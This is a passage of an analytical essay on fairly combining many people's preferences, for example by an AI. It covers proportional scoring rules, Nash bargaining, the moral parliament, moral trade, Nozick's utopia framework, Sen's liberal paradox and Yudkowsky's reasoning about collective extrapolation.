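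The theorem assumes that cases are spherically symmetric, meaning they are equally likely to lie in every direction from the centre, but real cases often aren't. If the charity's recipients differed greatly in size but were all about the same distance away, a weight on distance would rarely change the order, and the majority would win nearly every pair. Baharav and her co-authors tested less symmetric cases on real people's preferences and reported that the angular mean stayed proportional throughout.

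The guarantee also covers only people with identical vectors. If the thirty people's vectors all differed slightly, the theorem would guarantee each of them 1 per cent of pairs, not 30 per cent. A group of similar people may still do much better than that in practice.

### Proportionality in a single batch

A charity might want every day's list of recipients to be fair, as well as the long-run average, but no fixed scoring vector can guarantee this. If a day has only two recipients and the groups are opposed, one group gets its way and the other gets nothing.

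Longer lists help but do not remove the problem. Baharav and colleagues showed that for lists of three or more items, there are always groups for which a fixed scoring vector falls short on average, even if their shares correspond to whole numbers of pairs. This happens because the items on a list sometimes lie almost in a straight line, in a direction where the vector agrees with one group about every pair and with its opponents about none.

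The shortfall shrinks as lists get longer. For the seventy and the thirty, the bound guarantees that the worse-treated group on each list gets on average at least 12 per cent of its entitlement with ten items, 72 per cent with a hundred and 91 per cent with a thousand. These are worst-case figures, and the shortfall shrank faster in most of the experiments.

Rules that aren't fixed can do better. Proportional sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer introduced in 2025, uses the Borda count, where each voter gives an item more points the higher they rank it. The item with the most points takes first place. Voters then lose influence in proportion to how much they contributed to its score, and the process repeats for the next place. This gives every group its share of each list, apart from rounding. However, two recipients might swap places from one day to the next because the rest of the list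 has changed, which is harder to explain to them.

### Results on real preferences

The researchers compared five rules on three sets of real preferences. The first set, from the Moral Machine, contained one scoring vector for each of 137 countries. The second covered 404 people's views on who should receive a donated kidney, and the third covered 19 people's views on where to send donated food. For each set, the researchers generated 2,000 lists of ten cases.

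People largely agreed in the original data. The average angle between two scoring vectors was 21 degrees for the Moral Machine, 57 for kidneys and 62 for food. The researchers then created more disagreement by keeping only the two features that divided people most. For kidneys, these were a history of alcoholism and a criminal record.

The table shows how the worst-off person or country did under each rule, as a multiple of their entitlement, so a value of 1 is a fair share. The geometric median minimises the sum of straight-line distances without squaring them.

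| Data | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Geometric median | Borda | Proportional sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, all features | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Kidneys, all features | 134 | 135 | 132 | 133 | 135 |
| Food, all features | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Moral Machine, two features | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Kidneys, two features | 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 11 | 76 |
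| Food, two features | 1.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

On the original data, the choice of rule made almost no difference. With two features, the arithmetic mean gave someone less than a fair share in two of the three sets. The angular mean always gave at least a fair share, but ordinary Borda did better on two sets, and proportional sequential Borda did much better on all three.

However, a rule can pass this test and still decide against someone on nearly every pair, because the entitlements are tiny. Each of 404 people is entitled to 1/404 of the pairs, or about 0.25 per cent. On the two-feature kidney data, the worst-off person under the angular mean got 3.3 times this entitlement, but still agreed with the rule on less than 1 per cent of pairs. Under proportional sequential Borda, the worst-off person agreed on about 19 per cent.

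The angular mean looked better when the researchers chose samples of people who fell into a few sharply opposed clusters. As they added more people, each person's entitlement shrank, but the worst-off person's agreement with the angular mean stayed roughly constant. Under the arithmetic mean, the geometric median and ordinary Borda, that person's agreement with the result stayed close to the shrinking entitlement and often fell below it. This suggests that the angular mean protects groups of similar people, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

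The angular mean's advantage was less consistent when people had random weights instead of equal ones. On the two-feature Moral Machine data, the arithmetic mean then scored 2.4 and the angular mean 1.5. On the kidney data, the angular mean still passed in the long run with 3.4, but the average for the worst-off person on each list fell to 0.8, less than a fair share.

### What the minority wins

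The angular mean counts every pair equally, so it is open to the same objection as counting wins on separate decisions. In the food example, it reverses the majority's order only when two recipients' difference in size is small relative to their difference in distance. The thirty therefore tend to win the pairs that matter least to them.

If the difference in size measures how much each pair matters, the thirty win 30 per cent of the pairs but only about 21 per cent of the stakes. To win 30 per cent of the stakes, they would need a scoring vector about 66 degrees from the majority's instead of 54. That vector would give them 37 per cent of the pairs.

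Knowing how much each decision matters helps a minority only if the rule also gives the minority a share. Ranking each pair by the sum of everyone's differences in score takes stakes into account, but it gives the same result as the arithmetic mean, which gives the thirty nothing.

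## Bargaining between views

Adding up utilities takes account of how much each decision matters to people, but it can still leave a minority with nothing. Multiplying people's gains also takes account of stakes, and the product is zero if anyone gains nothing, so choosing the option with the largest product gives everyone something if any option does. The idea comes from bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked which deal two people should make when both would gain from a deal but they want different ones.

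### Nash's four conditions

Nash assumed that each person has cardinal utilities and that the two can agree on a lottery. If they make no deal, they get the disagreement point. He then set four conditions, given here for a group of any size:

- Efficiency: no available alternative may be better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- Symmetry: if swapping people around would change neither the disagreement point nor the combinations of utilities they could reach, everyone must gain equally.
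- Independence of scale: changing the units or the zero point of one person's utilities must not change the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the group would not have chosen must not change the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, warn that social choice theorists use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition from Nash's. Arrow's condition is about people changing their minds about a third option, while Nash's is about that option no longer being available.

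Only one rule meets all four of Nash's conditions. It selects the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point.

In the 100-person example, D is the disagreement point and is worth 0 to everyone, so each person's gain is simply their utility. With one factor per person, the product is the type 1 utility to the power of 70 times the type 2 utility to the power of 30. A and B both score zero. C scores more, but a lottery between A and C does better still. If A has probability a, a type 1 person expects 0.6 + 0.4a and a type 2 person expects 0.6(1 − a). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which lottery is best, so the quantity to maximise is

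70 ln(0.6 + 0.4a) + 30 ln(0.6(1 − a)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 28/(0.6 + 0.4a) = 30/(1 − a), so a = 0.25. The group should choose A with probability 25 per cent and C with probability 75 per cent. Type 1 people then expect 0.70 and type 2 people 0.45.

The same numbers show why the four conditions lead to the product:

1. Divide each type 1 person's utilities by 0.70 and each type 2 person's by 0.45. Independence of scale allows this. The lottery is now worth exactly 1 to each of the hundred people.
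2. On the new scale, A gives a total of 70/0.70 = 100. C also gives 100, made up of 60 for the seventy and 40 for the thirty. B gives about 67 and D gives 0, so no lottery among the options gives a total above 100.
3. Imagine a much longer list of options, containing every way of dividing a total of 100 or less among the hundred people. Swapping people around would leave this list unchanged, so symmetry requires equal gains. Efficiency requires a total of 100, so everyone must get 1.
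4. Now remove everything from the long list except what the group can really achieve. The lottery that gives everyone 1 is still there, so by Nash's fourth condition it must still be the choice.

The argument works for any set of options that includes lotteries. If some option had a total above 100 on the new scale, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the product, so the original outcome could not have had the largest product.

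### Why nobody is left at zero

In logarithmic form, the rule adds the logarithms of people's gains, so raising someone's gain from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8. As a gain approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so no benefit to the seventy could make up for leaving the thirty with no gain. Harmonic scoring behaves similarly because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on grows roughly like a logarithm.

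Bargaining protects people only if some available outcome is better for everyone than the disagreement point. If the group held a majority vote whenever talks failed, the disagreement point would be A. Nothing is better than A for the seventy, so they would refuse every change and the thirty would stay at zero.

The protection also covers expected gains, not final results, so the thirty still get nothing whenever the lottery selects A.

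A minority's expected utility depends on its size. With 99 people against one, the rule would give A a probability of 97.5 per cent, and the dissenter's expected utility would be only 0.015. If the majority had 60 people or fewer, the rule would choose C for certain. If A and B were the only options, the rule would give the same result as random dictatorship. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that this holds for any two options on which two sides disagree, as long as each side's disagreement utility equals what it would get from the other side's favourite.

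### Two rules that ignore numbers

Maximin, the egalitarian rule from the meeting example, ranks options only by their lowest utility. In the 100-person example it selects C, because any lottery that gives one group more than 0.6 gives the other less than 0.6.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule for two parties. They choose the efficient outcome that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Each group in the example could gain at most 1, so this rule also selects C, which gives both groups 60 per cent. Neither rule takes account of group size, so both would still select C if the split were 99 to 1. The Nash product would also select C if each group counted as one party.

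Unlike the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, maximin needs a common utility scale. If we doubled all the type 1 utilities, C would be worth 1.2 to the seventy and 0.6 to the thirty. Maximin would then choose a mix of 62.5 per cent C and 37.5 per cent B to equalize the two groups' utilities. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would still choose C, since it would give each group 60 per cent of its maximum.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's fourth condition with monotonicity. This requires that a party not end up worse off when new options let it do at least as well as before at every level of utility for the other party, and leave the other party's maximum unchanged. Maximizing the Nash product can violate this condition. Suppose the group discovers an option E, worth 0.9 to each type 1 person and 0.4 to each type 2 person. E only expands what the thirty type 2 people can get, but maximizing the Nash product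 now selects E with certainty, and their expected utility falls from 0.45 to 0.40. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule still selects C.

However, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule's choice can change when an option that nobody was going to choose is removed. If B disappeared from the original list, the thirty's maximum gain would fall to 0.6. The rule would move from C to a lottery with about a 29 per cent chance of A, and the thirty's expected gain would be 0.43. This seems hard on the thirty, because their claim to C was never based on getting B, though someone could argue that people who can hope for less should claim less.

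### Garrabrant's defence of the product

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant 2022), a sequence of online essays, is the most sustained recent defence of multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them. The title refers to the geometric mean, which for a hundred people is the hundredth root of the product of their utilities, so whatever maximises the product also maximises the geometric mean.

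Garrabrant began with a problem common to adding utilities and maximin. Under addition, someone who gets an enormous amount of utility from each cookie should receive nearly all the cookies. Under maximin, someone who dislikes everything and hardly gains from anything could absorb nearly all the group's effort. Since utilities have no natural units, changing the scale can turn anybody into either kind of person. Maximizing the product of people's gains avoids this, because multiplying one person's gains by a million multiplies every option's score by a million, leaving their ranking unchanged. This method still requires choosing a zero point and a weight for each person.

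He also showed that for any such problem there is a scale on which the Nash solution is optimal under both adding and maximin. In the example, this is the scale on which the lottery gives everyone 1. No option has a higher total on that scale, and nobody could get more than 1 without somebody else getting less.

This is weaker support than it seems for treating the product as a natural meeting point between the two rules, because the scale comes from the Nash solution itself and so gives no independent reason to accept that solution. Using that scale amounts to counting each type 2 person about 1.56 times as much as each type 1 person on the original scale. At exactly that weight, A and C have the same total, so adding ranks A equal to C, even though A gives the thirty nothing.

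### The moral parliament

Bargaining can also help a person decide what to do when they are unsure which moral theory is right and the theories they take seriously recommend different actions. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) sketched a solution he had developed with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

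For example, someone might give a 90 per cent probability to egoism, the view that they should look after only themselves, and 10 per cent to utilitarianism. Bostrom thought their parliament would let them live selfishly most of the time but have them give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction. Utilitarian delegates would care much more about this donation than about anything else the person might do.

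If the parliament decided by majority vote, the egoists would win every time. Bostrom therefore had the delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In reality, the option with the most votes always wins, so the person never has to act on a random draw.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) use the term "proportional chances voting" for the system that the delegates believe is in use. It differs from random dictatorship because the delegates negotiate before they vote. They can trade votes, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.

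In their main example, Kira is choosing dinner and has a parliament of 100:

| Delegates | Their view | Dishes they permit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only human welfare matters | Pork pie |
| 30 | The welfare of pigs matters too, but not that of clams | Linguine with clams |
| 10 | The welfare of all animals matters | Lentil curry |
| 20 | Eating pork is always wrong | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

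Fifty delegates support linguine, more than any other dish. But ten delegates object strongly to it and sixty object strongly to the pie, while nobody objects strongly to the curry. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry. This prediction is plausible but informal, because they don't specify how much each group would give up to avoid the others' choices.

Other details are missing. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that tried to formalise the idea, quotes Bostrom as saying that he had not settled who sets the agenda. He also wanted to forbid blackmail between delegates but had no full account of what the ban would rule out.

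### Trading votes

A persistent minority has nothing to trade under majority rule, because the majority doesn't need its votes. Under proportional chances voting, each of a hundred delegates controls one percentage point of an option's chance of winning, so even a small group has votes worth trading for.

Suppose seventy delegates disagree with thirty others about how to treat animals and how to spend public money. Each of the thirty values winning on animals at 10 and winning on spending at 1. Each of the seventy values them the other way around, at 1 and 10.

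| How the group decides | Utility to each of the seventy | Utility to each of the thirty |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on each issue | 11 | 0 |
| Proportional chances without trading | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Proportional chances with trading | 10 | 10 |

Without a trade, each of the seventy has a 70 per cent chance of winning each issue and expects 0.7 × 11 = 7.7. If the thirty support the seventy on spending in return for the seventy's votes on animals, each side wins the issue it cares about most and expects more than before. Under majority rule the seventy would refuse this trade, since they get 11 without it.

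Arbital borrowed the moral parliament to explain how a small group could protect animals under CEV, but a very small group may have too little to trade. If five delegates faced 95 with the same utilities, each of the 95 would expect a utility of 10.45 without a trade, so they would not give up the animal issue completely for a utility of 10. They would concede at most a 55 per cent chance of protecting animals. The five could be certain of protecting animals only if the 95 cared at least nineteen times as much about spending as about animals.

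Trading also can't help when both sides care most about the same issue, or when there is only one issue. The minority then depends on finding a compromise, or on the share of probability it started with.

### How much the disagreement point matters

If the delegates fail to agree, they expect a draw in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Their disagreement point is therefore random dictatorship rather than D. In the 100-person example, the Nash product now includes only gains above the 0.70 and 0.30 that the two types expect from the draw. If the product has one factor per person, the solution moves to 42.5 per cent A and 57.5 per cent C.

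| Disagreement point | Nash solution | Type 1 utility | Type 2 utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (0 for everyone) | A 25%, C 75% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Random dictatorship (0.70 and 0.30) | A 42.5%, C 57.5% | 0.77 | 0.345 |
| Random dictatorship, with equal bargaining power for the two groups | A 37.5%, C 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Changing the disagreement point lowers each type 2 person's expected utility by almost a quarter, although nobody's preferences have changed. The seventy's numerical advantage now counts twice, once in the draw and again in the exponents of the product. One participant in the *Polymath* discussion suggested giving the two sides equal bargaining power if they start from the draw. This avoids the double counting, but the thirty still do worse than they would if bargaining started from D.

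The seventy can reasonably reply that bargaining from D leaves them with 0.70, exactly what random dictatorship would have given them, so the thirty receive the whole benefit of compromise. Starting from random dictatorship divides that benefit between the groups. Which starting point is fairer depends on whether people are entitled to a proportional share of the decision before bargaining begins.

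The parliament's final step also changes the outcome. To give C a 57.5 per cent chance, about 58 delegates would vote for C and 42 for A. C wins outright, because the option with the most votes always wins. Type 1 people get 0.60, although their delegates agreed to the deal believing it was worth 0.77. If A and B were the only options, the delegates would split 70 to 30 and A would win outright, leaving the thirty with nothing. The hidden majority vote therefore helps the minority only when there is a good compromise. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would see through the deception.

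Bargaining also favours people who would do well without an agreement. Suppose that D is worth 0.7 to each type 1 person and 0 to each type 2 person, as in the earlier example about the status quo. The solution becomes a 77.5 per cent chance of A and a 22.5 per cent chance of C. Type 2 people then expect 0.135, which is better than the 0 they got when everyone had a full veto, but far below 0.45.

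The advantage can go to a minority instead. Suppose A and B are the only options, and that failing to agree would lower each type 1 person's utility by 3 and leave each type 2 person's unchanged. Maximizing the Nash product then selects B with certainty. The seventy type 1 people accept the option they like less because failing to agree would be much worse for them, and the thirty type 2 people get the option they prefer.

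A defender can reply that when an AI combines people's preferences, their actual power doesn't have to affect the bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make a similar point about moral theories. Theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, and we can pick whichever disagreement point gives sensible results. They suggest each theory's worst available option, random dictatorship, or doing nothing.

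This reply removes the unfairness of real bargaining, but the designer must still choose the starting point, which is the most important decision. Starting from D instead of random dictatorship raises the thirty's expected utility from 0.345 to 0.45, and Nash's conditions don't determine which to use. Arbital rejects random dictatorship as a starting point because it gives too much power to people who want to harm others.

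### Adding options and combining decisions

Some disagreement points move when the list of options changes. Suppose the disagreement point gives each person the utility of their own worst option, which is 0 for everyone in the original example. Now add an option F, worth −1 to each of the seventy type 1 people and 0 to each of the thirty type 2 people. Nobody would choose F, but it lowers the type 1 people's disagreement utility to −1. The choice that maximizes the Nash product then changes from the mix of A and C to C for certain, which lowers each type 1 person's utility by 0.10 and raises each type 2 person's by 0.15.

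This does not break Nash's fourth condition, which assumes the disagreement point stays fixed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for each person's worst option only among the efficient ones. F is not efficient, so adding it would then make no difference. Using D would also solve the problem, as long as doing nothing has the same results whatever else is on the list. Neither solution helps with option E, which lowered the thirty's utility even though D stayed fixed.

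The result also depends on which decisions the group combines. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny divides her confidence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours funding extinction prevention. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to homeless people.

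| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian value | Common-sense value |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, prevent extinction | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, prevent extinction | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, she maximizes the Nash product by tossing a fair coin for each one. The expected value is then 0 under each theory. If she combines them, she maximizes it by letting two die and giving the money to prevent extinction, which is worth 9 under each theory.

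Ideally, a person would bargain over every decision they might ever face at once, but this is impossible in practice. Newberry and Ord see this as a dilemma for the moral parliament. If the parliament considers decisions one at a time, it can produce a series of choices that is worse than some other series according to every theory. Considering all decisions together avoids this but gives little practical guidance. The parliament's preferences can also be cyclic when it compares options two at a time, like those of the voters in Condorcet's example.

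A very powerful AI might compare far larger bundles of decisions than a person could. It would still have to guess which decisions people will face later, and a minority could concede an issue now in return for getting its way on one that never comes up.

### Breaking with Harsanyi

The Nash product respects unanimity, but like Epstein and Segal's product for two people, it violates Harsanyi's premise that the collective ranking follows expected utility. In the 100-person example, A and B each score zero, but any lottery between them scores more.

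Many people will welcome this because it gives the thirty a chance, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it rewards the wrong thing. They describe James, who has money to give away but is unsure whether relieving poverty or helping animals does more good. Many people in his position want to divide the money, and if each theory values every pound equally, maximizing the Nash product means dividing it in proportion to his confidence in each theory. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

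However, the Nash product gives dividing the money the same score as a weighted coin toss that sends all of it to one cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide the money would be as happy to toss the coin. If the hundred people also had an option worth 0.70 to type 1 and 0.45 to type 2 for certain, the Nash product would rank it equal to the mix of A and C. The thirty might see a large difference, because the mix has a 25 per cent chance of leaving them with nothing.

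One fix is to take the logarithm of the utility each person actually ends up with, and then average over the lottery. Any chance of A would then count as infinitely bad, because A leaves the thirty at zero, and the group would choose C with certainty. This version follows expected utility but violates unanimity. If C were worth only 0.45 to everyone, all one hundred people would prefer a fair coin toss between A and B, but the rule would still choose C.

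Garrabrant accepts the break with expected utility and defends it with the example of a married couple, here Ann and Ben, who are deciding where to live. Ann prefers Atlanta and Ben prefers Boston. Ben also has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would love and which Ann likes no more than Boston. Suppose the cities have these utilities:

| City | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 |
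| Boston | 2 | 5 |
| California | 2 | 20 |

If they had to choose between Atlanta and Boston, Boston would have the higher product, 10 to 3. Before they hear about the job, though, they should plan to move to Atlanta if Ben doesn't get it. With that plan Ann expects 2.2 and Ben expects 16.2, for a product of about 35.6. With Boston as the second choice, the product would be 2 × 17 = 34. Ben's good prospects in California make it fair for Ann to get her choice if he doesn't get the job.

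If the job falls through, Ben could point out that a fresh calculation would send them to Boston. Garrabrant answers that they should keep to their plan because Ben has already had his chance. He assumes that Ben has no adequate way to compensate Ann for moving to Boston, which rules out a deal that would leave both better off. His answer is convincing for a couple who made a fair agreement, but it would also bind the thirty. If the mix of A and C turned out to be A, they would have no grounds to reopen the decision, however much they had lost.

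Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compared bargaining with a form of averaging that first rescales each theory's utilities to have the same spread. Both methods respond to how much a theory has at stake, and neither needs a natural common scale. In 2019 they tentatively preferred averaging, mainly because of the coin toss and Jenny's two decisions. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, they say that which method is better is an open question.

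Rescaling makes little difference in the 100-person example, because everyone's utilities already run from 0 to 1. Averaging would still choose A, and the thirty would get nothing. That drawback would be minor if type 1 and type 2 were moral theories, since one of them might be false, but it is much more serious when they are people.

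## Letting groups decide separately

People who disagree can sometimes live apart, whereas a person torn between moral theories has only one life to guide by them. In the 100-person example, if the seventy could live under A while the thirty lived under B, everyone would get a utility of 1. The total would be 100, compared with 70 if everybody lived under A. No method that chooses a single option for everyone can match this, because no option on the list is both groups' favourite.

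### Nozick's framework for utopia

The best-known argument for letting groups live apart is in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), by the philosopher Robert Nozick. He listed a few dozen very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Buddha, and said he thought no one kind of society could be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework within which people can found communities, join any that accept them, and leave when they like.

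The communities need not be liberal. One could abolish private property and another could require daily prayer, as long as members were free to leave. A central authority would settle disputes between communities, stop them from attacking each other and enforce the right to leave.

Nozick's second argument was that nobody knows enough to design the best society in advance, so people should try many designs and abandon the ones that work badly. This would be a good reason for variety even if everyone needed the same kind of life. The argument is weaker if an AI can already work out what people would want after trying the alternatives.

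The right to leave also protects people who stay in a community. Nozick imagined that anyone could create a world to live in, and that everyone in that world could do the same. If Ann created a world full of servants, they would leave and create one like it without her. She could keep them only by making them better off with her than without her. Similarly, thirty people who lose every vote might still get decent treatment from a majority that wanted them to stay.

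This protection weakens as leaving becomes harder. Suppose that by moving away, each type 2 person would lose friends and work worth 0.7, so that living under B elsewhere would be worth only 0.3. The seventy could then keep them by offering slightly more than 0.3. Nozick acknowledged that real communities differ from his imaginary worlds. People can't invent new neighbours, communities interfere with one another, and it takes effort to find out what life is like elsewhere.

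### Dividing the long-run future

People can also divide resources without living in separate places. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply this idea to the far future. Suppose most people want a pleasant world by ordinary standards, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much wellbeing as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get a future close to the best it could imagine.

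The arrangement works because the groups value different things. Suppose there are 100 galaxies, and each group starts with a share of every galaxy in proportion to its numbers. The thirty value all galaxies equally, at 0.01 each. The seventy value the Milky Way at 0.99 and the other 99 galaxies at 0.01 combined. The seventy's starting share is worth 0.70 to them, and the thirty's is worth 0.30. If the thirty swap their share of the Milky Way for the seventy's share of the other 99, each group ends up with galaxies it values at 0.99.

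Groups might also trade because one is more patient than the other, or more willing to take risks. Sometimes they can use the same resources to satisfy both groups. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they could create a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

Forethought is less optimistic about groups that value every additional galaxy as much as the last, wherever it is, and want to use it in incompatible ways. Those groups have little to trade, so the outcome depends almost entirely on their starting shares. If the seventy started with 70 galaxies and the thirty with 30, they would stay at 0.70 and 0.30. Random dictatorship gives the same figures, but it leaves the thirty with a 70 per cent chance of nothing, whereas here they would get their 0.30 for certain. If the groups could also use galaxies for the compromise C, they could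 devote 25 to A and 75 to C, which would give the thirty a certain 0.45.

Similar views can be harder to reconcile than very different ones. Two people who both care most about worship, but of different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

Even if groups can't improve on their starting shares, dividing resources can spare them the damage of a conflict. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for winner-takes-all control. If the seventy had a 70 per cent chance of winning such a fight, a peaceful 70 to 30 split would give each side the share it could expect on average from fighting, without the damage.

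Private ownership can also lead people to neglect things they all want. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can spend it on simulations of themselves or on something that everybody values. Suppose the simulations are worth 1 to the owner, and each galaxy spent on the shared good is worth 0.001 to each person. An owner who switched to the shared good alone would give up 1 to gain 0.001, but if all million switched, each would get 1,000. They would need an agreement covering all the galaxies, even though each has its own owner.

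### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) studies agreements that people can make because their moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Neither would make the sacrifice without the deal, but both think the deal makes the world better.

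People on opposite sides of an issue can still trade. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they could instead give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could still redirect $1,000 each, leaving $9,000 for his campaign.

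The deal can also work when the two donors disagree about the facts. Suppose each donor thinks their own campaign uses money twice as well as the other. Each then sees the two original donations as equivalent to a net $500 for their own side. They should prefer to send $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

Trade can help with some choices that people can't divide. Ord imagines two people who could work on their own projects on Sunday or join forces on one of them. Suppose each person values working alone at 1, working together on their own project at 2, and working together on the other's project at 0.8. Neither will agree to help the other for nothing in return, but tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 1.4 on average to each. If the same choice comes up every week, they can take turns. They could also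 pick one project and have its owner redirect some charitable donations to a cause the other prefers. Ord expects such side payments to work better than a coin toss in most cases.

Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Receipts, inspections or a deposit can help with the first problem, but Ord thought contracts could do nothing about the second. An AI that could reliably predict what Paul would have done otherwise might solve it.

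Existing attempts have also run into legal trouble. Before the 2012 American presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charity instead. Its founder asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, but the commissioners split three to three. The site closed before anyone could trade.

Moral trade improves on what people would otherwise do, but it does not make that starting point fair. Victoria has to pay because Paul is free to eat meat. If the law banned meat, he would have to pay her. Ord notes that somebody might start eating meat just to be paid to stop. He thinks this could waste some of the benefits of trade but would not make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they saw the offers making things worse. Even so, a deal can be bad by the standards of people who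 had no part in it.

### When people care how others live

Nozick distinguished between utopians who want their ideal community to exist somewhere, those who hope to persuade everyone to join it, and those who would force everyone to join. His framework can satisfy the first group and lets the second try to persuade people, but it cannot satisfy the third.

Averaging might side with the third group. Suppose the seventy want everybody to live under A, and get only 0.5 each if the thirty live under B. Separation would then total 70 × 0.5 + 30 × 1 = 65, while making everyone live under A would total 70, so averaging would not let the thirty separate. Anyone who defends their right to separate has to give less weight to preferences about other people's lives, or limit what those preferences can decide.

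Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that protecting private choices can conflict even with unanimous preferences. In his example of a private choice, you should be able to have pink walls even if most people want them white. He proved that no rule can accept all possible preferences, respect unanimity, and let at least two people each settle at least one private matter without sometimes producing circular rankings.

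His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either one of them will read it or nobody will. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
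|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, only Prude's reading is at stake. He would rather not, so "nobody" must rank above "Prude".
2. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, only Lewd's reading is at stake. He would like to, so "Lewd" must rank above "nobody".
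3. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so "Prude" must rank above "Lewd".

The ranking is circular. If each man decides for himself whether to read the book, Lewd will read it, although both would prefer Prude to read it.

Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on an academic blog, argues that this is not a problem for liberalism. The two men are free to make a contract under which Prude reads the book and Lewd does not, and a liberal has no reason to stop them, however odd the arrangement. This is a good answer for two people who can talk to each other, although someone may have to check that Prude reads the book. It is less helpful for an AI that works from people's preferences without asking for their agreement. The AI would have to decide whether a shared preference was enough to justify giving Prude the book, or whether he had to agree first.

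Another solution, protecting private choices only when nobody else objects to them, would fail exactly when people needed the protection. A better solution might be to require unanimous agreement on general rules about rights, then let people do as they like within those rules. Prude and Lewd might both accept a rule that everyone chooses their own reading, even though it sometimes leads to an outcome that neither prefers. According to Zamora Bonilla's article about Sen's theorem on the website Mapping Ignorance, Chung (2019) proved that the conflict can still arise under more sophisticated assumptions.

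### Why Yudkowsky would not start with individual wishes

Somebody has to decide what counts as a private matter and who is entitled to one, so Yudkowsky thought that giving each person their own extrapolated wish might be a good system to end up with but a bad one to start with. He called the move from a collective procedure to an individual one a "one-way hatch", because nobody would have the power to correct the boundaries between people afterwards.

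Yudkowsky's main example was infants. A six-month-old baby does not know that it is supposed to become an adult. That idea belongs to its parents and, in a sense, to its genes. An AI that extrapolated only the baby's own wishes might instead turn it into a strange and very capable kind of infant. The point also applied to people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what most others would consider a rescue. Yudkowsky thought 95 per cent of people might reasonably want to overrule such wishes, but allowed that a later civilisation might disagree.

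Christian Rovner, who questioned Yudkowsky about the proposal, was uneasy about letting a majority override rights. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky answered that guaranteeing this would mean building individual control into the system from the start, and so choosing libertarianism for all humanity. He conceded that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allowed coercion. But he wasn't sure it was, and only the collective procedure left both possibilities open. He said he would favour the individual procedure if it were the one people could later reverse.

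He refused to write a bill of rights into the initial procedure for the same reason. He expected that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would include a bill of rights in whatever replaced that procedure.

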